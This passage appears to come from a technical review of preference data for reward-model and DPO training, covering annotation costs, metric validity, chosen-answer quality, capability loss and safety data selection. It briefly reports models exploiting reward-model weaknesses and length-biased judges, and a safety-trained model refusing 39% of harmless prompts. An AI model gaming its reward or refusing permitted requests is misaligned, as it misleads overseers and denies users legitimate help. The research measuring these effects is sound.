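The second stage was automated. It kept pairs whose labels agreed with the reward model and sent the others to language models. It also used a second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, as a check. Liu and colleagues then flipped the labels of some discarded pairs and put them back, which improved the reward models. Yeh and Li found that flipping labels usually did worse than removing the pairs, but the flipped labels here had a reported agreement of 92%, so most of the flips were probably correct.

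Human annotation cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair and took 10 seconds to 5 minutes. A team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. This suggests a total of roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, costing between $8,000 and $80,000.

If labeling errors were random, paying people for labels would make little sense. On subjective pairs, language models agreed with the verified labels 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people working without language models. By the formula for random errors, one human label is worth about four model labels, but it costs about 600 times as much as one model label at the prices given earlier.

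In the experiments, however, adding pairs filtered only by language models raised the reward model's average benchmark score by just 0.1 points over the starting model, which could be chance. With human filtering, the gain was 2.3 points. This is probably because language models repeat the same mistakes, so buying more of their labels doesn't average the mistakes out. Showing the language models similar human-verified examples raised the reward model's score by 0.9 points over filtering without examples.

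Human labour alone was not enough either. In another experiment, most of the benefit came from giving annotators the means to check the answers. The starting reward model scored 71.0. It improved to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, to 72.1 when they also had the descriptions, and to 74.2 when they followed the full procedure with search engines and language models. The three groups of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotation may not be real.

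With an early version of the collection, Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs to the training data, but the resulting model didn't outperform the starting one. Labelling that many pairs with GPT-4o would cost about $13,000. By contrast, about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters.

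They suggest planning a budget B with the formula

B ≈ c_H × (human-verified pairs) + c_L1 × (pairs labelled with human examples) + c_L2 × (pairs filtered automatically)

and assume prices of $0.50, $0.05 and $0.01. Their example for $50,000 spends $25,000 on 50,000 human-verified pairs and the other $25,000 on 500,000 pairs labelled with human examples. It also includes several million automatically filtered pairs, but the first two items have already used up the money. A plan that fits would be 50,000 human-verified pairs, 200,000 labelled with human examples and 1.5 million filtered automatically, for $25,000, $10,000 and $15,000. Liu and colleagues recommend stopping when another million curated pairs adds less than a chosen amount, such as 0.3 points, to the average benchmark score.

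## Whether preference-data metrics predict the behaviour of the trained model

People measure preference data before training to predict which dataset will produce the better model. A metric has predictive validity if it ranks datasets, or subsets of one dataset, in the same order as the models later trained on them perform. A metric can detect wrong labels well and still lack predictive validity if those labels make little difference to the final model.

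Three links connect a data metric to user satisfaction. The metric has to predict the accuracy of a reward model trained on the data, that accuracy has to predict the language model's behaviour, measured by its win rate, and the win rate has to reflect what people want. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors were independent, the overall correlation would be 0.8³, or about 0.51. DPO can skip the reward model, although many DPO datasets get their labels from one.

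Shen and colleagues studied the link between data and reward models and found that adding pairs from the same dataset usually didn't raise a reward model's score on RewardBench. The experiments below test the other two links or directly test how the data affects the language model.

### Reward-model accuracy and the trained model

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* describes a direct test from 2024. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored them all. Each reward model's highest-scoring answer became the chosen answer, and the rejected answer came from a random rank that was the same for every reward model. The team then trained a copy of the language model with DPO on each of the nine datasets, so only the choice of reward model differed.

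Over six days, users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes. The best of the nine models scored 1216, the worst 1172 and the original 1178. On the usual scale for these scores, a gap of 44 points means people prefer the better model's answer about 56% of the time. Four of the nine models scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, led to the lowest score.

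The team compared these results with tests of the reward models themselves, including one on 16,038 earlier votes from Chatbot Arena and another on 2,555 prompts with answers that a program could check. Accuracy on the human votes predicted the final scores best. Agreement with people's ranking of 20 well-known language models had almost no relation to those scores. Errors on individual answers can average out in such a ranking, but they still affect DPO because it trains on individual pairs.

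The correlation rose to 0.80 when the team judged each reward model by a score close to its worst across types of prompt. For example, a reward model that is 70% accurate on five types of prompt and 45% accurate on mathematics has a higher average than one that is 65% accurate on all six, but it will choose the wrong answer in mathematics more often than the right one. The paper suggests that a language model can exploit any such weakness during training. In this experiment the language model never interacted with the reward model during training, but picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers has a similar effect, because it favours answers that the reward model overrates.

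Accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes had an advantage as a predictor, since the final scores and most of the training prompts came from the same website. It may predict less well for a product with different users. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results, but the team chose reward models that were already near the top of RewardBench, so the test can't show whether the benchmark separates good reward models from bad ones.

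Later work also found that a high RewardBench score does not guarantee a better trained model. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, labelled the same answers with a Skywork reward model, which scored 94.3 on RewardBench, and with an ordinary Llama model prompted to write a score, which reached 84.0. DPO training on the Llama model's labels produced a language model that scored 1.4 points higher on average. This fits Malik and colleagues' finding that RewardBench 2 scores predict results much less well for PPO than for best-of-N sampling.

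### Win rates and what people want

Votes from real users are closer to what people want than a language model's judgements, but style affects them too. When the Chatbot Arena team adjusted the final scores for style, accuracy on human votes predicted the scores slightly less well. Accuracy on the prompts with checkable answers predicted the adjusted scores as well as the original ones.

The same paper includes a deliberately simple reward model that judges answers by length. Given one right and one wrong answer, it picked the right one 46% of the time on average, and only 31% in programming. A judge that strongly favours long answers could therefore reward a model for getting worse at programming. People who vote after reading two answers once may not notice the decline either, because they would have to run the code to detect it.

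### Changing one property at a time

Public preference datasets differ in many ways at once, so comparing them rarely shows which property caused a difference in results. He and colleagues varied how a judge labels the answers, which prompts the dataset contains, and how the answers are paired. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been through SFT, collected answers from 17 open models, and had a larger language model score them from 0 to 9.

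The simplest labelling methods worked best. After DPO, the trained model averaged 43.5 when the judge had scored one answer at a time and 41.5 when it had compared two answers side by side. Adding detailed guidelines and explanations to the comparison lowered the average to 40.3. Asking the judge for one score also worked better than averaging five scores sampled with more randomness.

Prompts worked best when different models' answers to them received similar scores. These prompts did 2.2 points better than prompts that two language models had rated as high quality. He et al. think that small differences between answers teach finer distinctions than obvious errors do.

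Pairs with a score gap of 2 or 3 beat pairs with a gap of 1 by 1.3 points and pairs with a gap of 4 or more by 5.4 points. With the mix of gaps held constant, pairs whose chosen answer scored at least 8 beat those whose chosen answer scored 6 or less by 9.4 points.

He and colleagues then added their recommendations one after another, always with 14,000 pairs:

| Preference data | Average score | Change |
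|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 34.03 | |
| Side-by-side comparisons | 40.37 | +6.34 |
| Separate scores for each answer | 42.15 | +1.78 |
| Also moderate score gaps | 42.60 | +0.45 |
| Also high-scoring chosen answers | 43.96 | +1.36 |
| Also one answer per pair from the model itself | 44.61 | +0.65 |
| Also prompts with similar answer scores | 45.68 | +1.07 |

High-scoring chosen answers added only 1.4 points here, compared with 9.4 points between the extremes. A metric can separate very good data from very bad data and still help little in choosing between two reasonable datasets.

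Most of the total gain over side-by-side comparisons also came from three chat tests judged by a language model. Scores rose by 7 to 9 points on those tests and by about 2 points on the two collections that mostly check answers automatically.

A dataset's average score or margin doesn't record which model wrote each answer, so it can miss a serious problem. In an experiment by He and colleagues, half the answers in each of three datasets came from the model being trained and half from other models. When each source supplied both chosen and rejected answers, the trained model averaged 29.4 on three tests. It averaged 23.4 when all the chosen answers came from the model itself. When all the rejected answers came from it, the average was 15.9, slightly below the 16.9 it scored before preference training. The researchers suspect that the model learned to recognise an answer's source instead of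 its quality.

### Why the chosen answer may matter most

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that a preference dataset's value depends mainly on the quality of its chosen answers. Let π_w(y|x) be the probability that answer y appears as the chosen answer to prompt x, and π_l(y|x) the probability that it appears as the rejected one. If the chosen and rejected answers are independent of each other, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

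π_DPO(y|x) ∝ (π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x))^(1/β) × π_ref(y|x)

With β = 1 and invented probabilities for four kinds of answer, the formula gives:

| Answer | Reference model | Chosen | Rejected | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 20% | 60% | 10% | 69% |
| Fair | 40% | 38% | 30% | 29% |
| Off topic | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.2% |
| Garbled | 20% | 1% | 10% | 1.2% |

If the rejected answers get worse, so that 50% are garbled and 10% are off topic, the trained model still gives an excellent answer 69% of the time. If the chosen answers get worse instead, so that 30% are excellent and 68% are fair, that figure drops to 39%.

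The formula doesn't imply that chosen answers matter more in general, though. If 20% of the rejected answers are excellent and 20% fair, the trained model gives an excellent answer only 43% of the time, even with the original chosen answers. The argument shows that making bad rejected answers even worse achieves little, but not that rejecting good answers is harmless.

Pan and colleagues also consider a form of online DPO in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the current model writes the rejected ones. With a small β, every pair has nearly the same weight, so the rejected answers contribute the average gradient of the model's own log-probabilities. That average is always zero, because the probabilities of all answers add up to one:

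Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

The remaining objective is close to SFT on the chosen answers, plus a small penalty for moving away from the reference model. In an experiment with UltraFeedback prompts, online DPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% for SFT on the same chosen answers.

This seems to conflict with He and colleagues' result, where using the model's own answers as the rejected ones did so much damage. The difference may be that their rejected answers stayed fixed while the model changed. In the formula for π_DPO, a β of 0.1 raises the ratio to the tenth power, so a phrase twice as common in the chosen answers as in the rejected ones would become about a thousand times more likely relative to other phrases. In the online version, this pressure disappears as the model starts to write like the chosen answers.

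### Testing the quality of the chosen answer

Pan and colleagues tested their argument on the same SFT model that He and colleagues used. They ranked five answers to each prompt with a Skywork reward model and averaged the results over three training runs. On UltraFeedback prompts, with the worst answer always rejected, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 25.8 to 36.5 as the chosen answer improved from second-worst to best. With the best answer always chosen, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 whichever answer was rejected.

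The pattern is less regular on other tests. On UltraFeedback, the mathematics and instruction-following scores that Pan and colleagues report dip in the middle as the chosen answer gets better, although they describe a steady improvement on every benchmark. On the smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset, every version of DPO made the model worse at following instructions.

To separate the quality of the chosen answer from the gap between the two answers, they built six more datasets:

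| Dataset | Average reward of chosen answer | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, large gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| Same chosen answers, smaller gap | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| High quality, small gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| Same chosen answers, larger gap | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| Low quality, large gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| Low quality, small gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

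Improving the chosen answers raised the score by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the reward gap between chosen and rejected answers stayed similar. Widening the gap with the same chosen answers raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Per unit of reward, the score rose by 2.3 to 4.0 points from improving the chosen answer and by 0.3 to 0.9 from widening the gap. But improving the chosen answer at a constant gap also means improving the rejected one, so part of the larger effect could come from better rejected answers.

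Across these six datasets, the average reward of the chosen answers has a rank correlation of 0.97 with the trained models' scores, compared with 0.49 for the average gap. This small test favours the first metric, because Pan and colleagues built the datasets to differ in that property.

In another of their experiments, replacing 10% of the data with pairs that included rejected answers from the model itself raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4, although the average reward of the chosen answers stayed the same. The source of the rejected answers, which the metric does not measure, therefore mattered more here than the size of the gap.

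Comparing SFT with ordinary DPO on the same chosen answers also suggests that rejected answers are useful. DPO with the worst answers as rejected beat SFT by 3.2 points on MMLU, 3.3 on instruction following and 5.1 on TruthfulQA, but by only 0.7 on AlpacaEval 2, so the chat score alone would show little benefit from the rejected answers.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, argue that rejected answers dominate the DPO loss and can prevent training from making the chosen answers more likely. That is compatible with Pan and colleagues' results. A log-probability can fall without limit but can't rise above zero, so training can keep reducing the loss by making the rejected answer less likely, whatever its quality. Cho and colleagues' solution limits the rejected answer's influence.

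*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes an older method that instead filters by the quality of the chosen answer, discarding a pair if a reward model scores that answer below one the current model writes. By this rule, a dataset that is good enough for a weak model may contain little of use to a stronger one, so a single quality score can't predict its value for both.

### Capability loss

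Oh and colleagues' experiments showed that win rates can rise while benchmark scores fall. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, make this trade-off part of the selection problem:

maximise R(S) − F(S) over subsets S of the allowed size

R is the gain in alignment, and F is the average loss on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, programming, mathematics and instruction following. Alignment here is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This is not a win rate, because nobody judges the answers the model writes.

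Their method, BALIGN, gives each pair a risk score based on three features:

- The reference margin is the average log-probability per token of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer, under the model before preference training.
- The length difference is the number of tokens in the chosen answer minus the number in the rejected one.
- The similarity to general data measures how many distinctive words the prompt and chosen answer share with data like the benchmarks.

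A large positive reference margin suggests the model already prefers the chosen answer and has little to learn. A large negative margin means training has to overturn a strong preference, which may take large changes to the parameters. For Llama, Kim and colleagues penalise positive margins three times as heavily as negative ones, so a margin of +0.4 gets a risk of 0.30 and a margin of −0.4 gets a risk of 0.10.

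Answer length matters because DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens. Suppose the chosen answer has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02. The difference between the answers' total log-probabilities grows by 6 − 2 = 4, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better.

To test each feature, Kim and colleagues sorted HH-RLHF into five equal groups by risk and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each group:

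| Risk group | Reference margin: loss | Reference margin: gain | Length: loss | Length: gain | Similarity: loss | Similarity: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.08 | 3.33 | 0.38 | 3.20 | 0.95 | 3.80 |
| Second | 0.37 | 3.46 | 0.82 | 2.95 | 1.43 | 3.93 |
| Third | 0.52 | 4.02 | 1.77 | 2.26 | 0.73 | 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 3.33 | 1.35 | 3.20 | 0.84 | 2.61 |
| Highest | 3.48 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 3.12 | 0.85 | 1.67 |

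The reference margin is most useful for finding the worst fifth of the data, since the other four groups lost less than one point each. Similarity to general data predicted a smaller gain in alignment but not a larger loss of capability. This only partly fits the paper's theory that training on similar text interferes with what the model already knows.

BALIGN rescales the three risks, adds them up and keeps the pairs with the lowest total. Scoring takes at most one forward pass per pair. The table shows the results for Llama when each selection method kept 5% of the pairs:

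| Training data | Helpfulness: gain | Loss | Net | Harmlessness: gain | Loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 3.76 | 5.35 | −1.59 | 8.67 | 5.42 | 3.25 |
| Random 5% | 3.16 | 2.09 | 1.07 | 7.00 | 1.08 | 5.92 |
| Selective DPO | 5.64 | 5.18 | 0.46 | 10.53 | 5.41 | 5.12 |
| BeeS | 4.36 | 3.54 | 0.82 | 9.37 | 3.00 | 6.37 |
| BALIGN | 4.61 | 0.86 | 3.75 | 10.82 | 0.93 | 9.89 |

Selective DPO, which keeps the easiest pairs, had the largest gain in helpfulness but a lower net score than random choice on both tasks, mostly because the model got much worse at following instructions. A study that reported only alignment would rank these methods very differently. BALIGN also had the best net score on both tasks with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

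The net score weights a point of preference accuracy and a point on the benchmarks equally, a choice that may not match what users value. Selective DPO would come out ahead on helpfulness if a point of capability loss counted less than about a quarter as much as a point of preference accuracy. BALIGN also had some advantage because Kim and colleagues tuned its settings on reserved questions from the same benchmarks.

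Some of the differences are also small. On harmlessness, BALIGN's capability loss was 0.15 points smaller than that of random choice. Solving one more of the 164 problems in the programming benchmark would change the five-benchmark average by 0.12 points.

### Attacks and refusals

Safety training creates a similar problem, because a model that refuses every request will pass any test of resistance to harmful prompts. Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, select safety data with a method that doesn't need a reward model. They represent each pair by the difference between the model's hidden states for the two answers:

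z = h(chosen) − h(rejected)

Two pairs with differences in the same direction probably have much the same effect on the model in training. The method takes the main directions in the largest dataset, adds directions specific to each other dataset, and greedily picks pairs that cover as many of these directions as possible. Like SPICE, it measures coverage with a log-determinant. In the main experiment, it selected 30,000 of 259,000 pairs (11.6%) from five datasets.

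Zhang and colleagues used six benchmarks. Robustness is the average share of attacks that fail on four of them, and utility is the average score on the other two, which cover truthfulness and toxic language:

| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B: robustness | Utility | Gemma 3 1B: robustness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 52.5 | 61.6 | 41.0 |
| Random 30,000 | 81.1 | 54.1 | 69.2 | 43.5 |
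| Sampled from clusters | 89.8 | 57.0 | 74.9 | 48.7 |
| Selected by reward model | 96.0 | 55.9 | 71.7 | 46.0 |
| DOG-DPO | 96.6 | 57.6 | 77.3 | 47.1 |
| All 259,000 | 97.7 | 60.3 | 74.4 | 45.9 |

With Llama, DOG-DPO achieved 95% of the full dataset's gain in robustness but only 66% of its gain in utility. With Gemma, it beat the full dataset on both measures. The paper says DOG-DPO also had the best utility of the selection methods on Gemma, but the clustering method scored higher.

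Neither utility test covers mathematics, programming or ordinary requests, so the results provide little evidence about capability loss. In another experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained with Selective DPO resisted every attack on three benchmarks, which would have ranked it first on attack success alone. However, it also refused 39% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, which contains harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them.

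### Correlations over a few datasets

A metric can also appear to predict results by chance. The rank correlation between a metric and the models' scores over n datasets, if there are no ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a dataset's two ranks. With five datasets, the number that Djuhera and colleagues compared, a correlation of 0.9 or more requires Σd² to be 2 or less. Only the identical order and the four orders that swap two neighbours meet this condition. There are 120 possible orders, so a useless metric reaches 0.9 with probability 5/120, or about 4%.

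Someone who tries 12 unrelated metrics has a 40% chance that at least one will reach a correlation of 0.9. If −0.9 would also count as a discovery, the chance rises to about 65%. Researchers can test more metrics than they intended without noticing, because each new threshold, subset or benchmark creates another comparison.

Kim and colleagues' risk groups meet this standard fairly well. The reference margin and the length difference have rank correlations of 1.0 and 0.9 with capability loss, and similarity has a rank correlation of −0.9 with the alignment gain. Three correlations this strong out of six would be unlikely by chance. However, the groups all come from one dataset and one model, so they don't show that the scores can rank different datasets.

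The Chatbot Arena experiment had only nine reward models, so a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.96. The paper also reports correlations for seven metrics on seven groups of prompts, or 49 in total. The best of 49 unrelated metrics would typically reach about 0.7 by chance. Many of these metrics overlap, which reduces the risk of a high correlation by chance, but the experiment can't establish that a reward model's worst score is a better predictor than its average.

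### An adequate validation study

A convincing study would choose a few metrics in advance and state whether each should rise or fall with the quality of the trained model. It would need about 20 datasets to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6, or about 30 if it tested ten metrics and corrected for the number of tests. The datasets should come from different sources, because 20 subsets of UltraFeedback share most of their strengths and weaknesses. They should also contain the same number of tokens, because otherwise a metric may predict model quality just by tracking dataset size.

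Each dataset needs several training runs. Random variation between runs lowers the highest correlation that a metric can reach:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation that is real)

If half the variation between the models' scores is noise, even a perfect metric will show a correlation of only about 0.71.

The study should repeat the comparison with at least two base models and more than one training method, since a result for DPO may not hold for PPO. It should report human preferences, general benchmarks and refusals of harmless requests separately. The judge should be unrelated to any reward model that the metrics use, to avoid shared biases. The metrics should also be required to predict better than simple alternatives, such as the average length of the chosen answers, and the best one should then be tested on datasets that were not used to choose it.

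Many research groups could afford such a study. Training two base models on each of twenty datasets, with three runs each, would take 120 runs. If each run took 8 GPU hours, as training on UltraMix did for Djuhera and colleagues, the computing would cost about $2,900 at $3 per GPU hour. Buying as many human votes as the Chatbot Arena experiment collected would cost about $8,200 at $0.67 each. That many votes isn't enough to compare all 120 models precisely, so people could judge one run for each dataset and an automatic judge could cover the rest.
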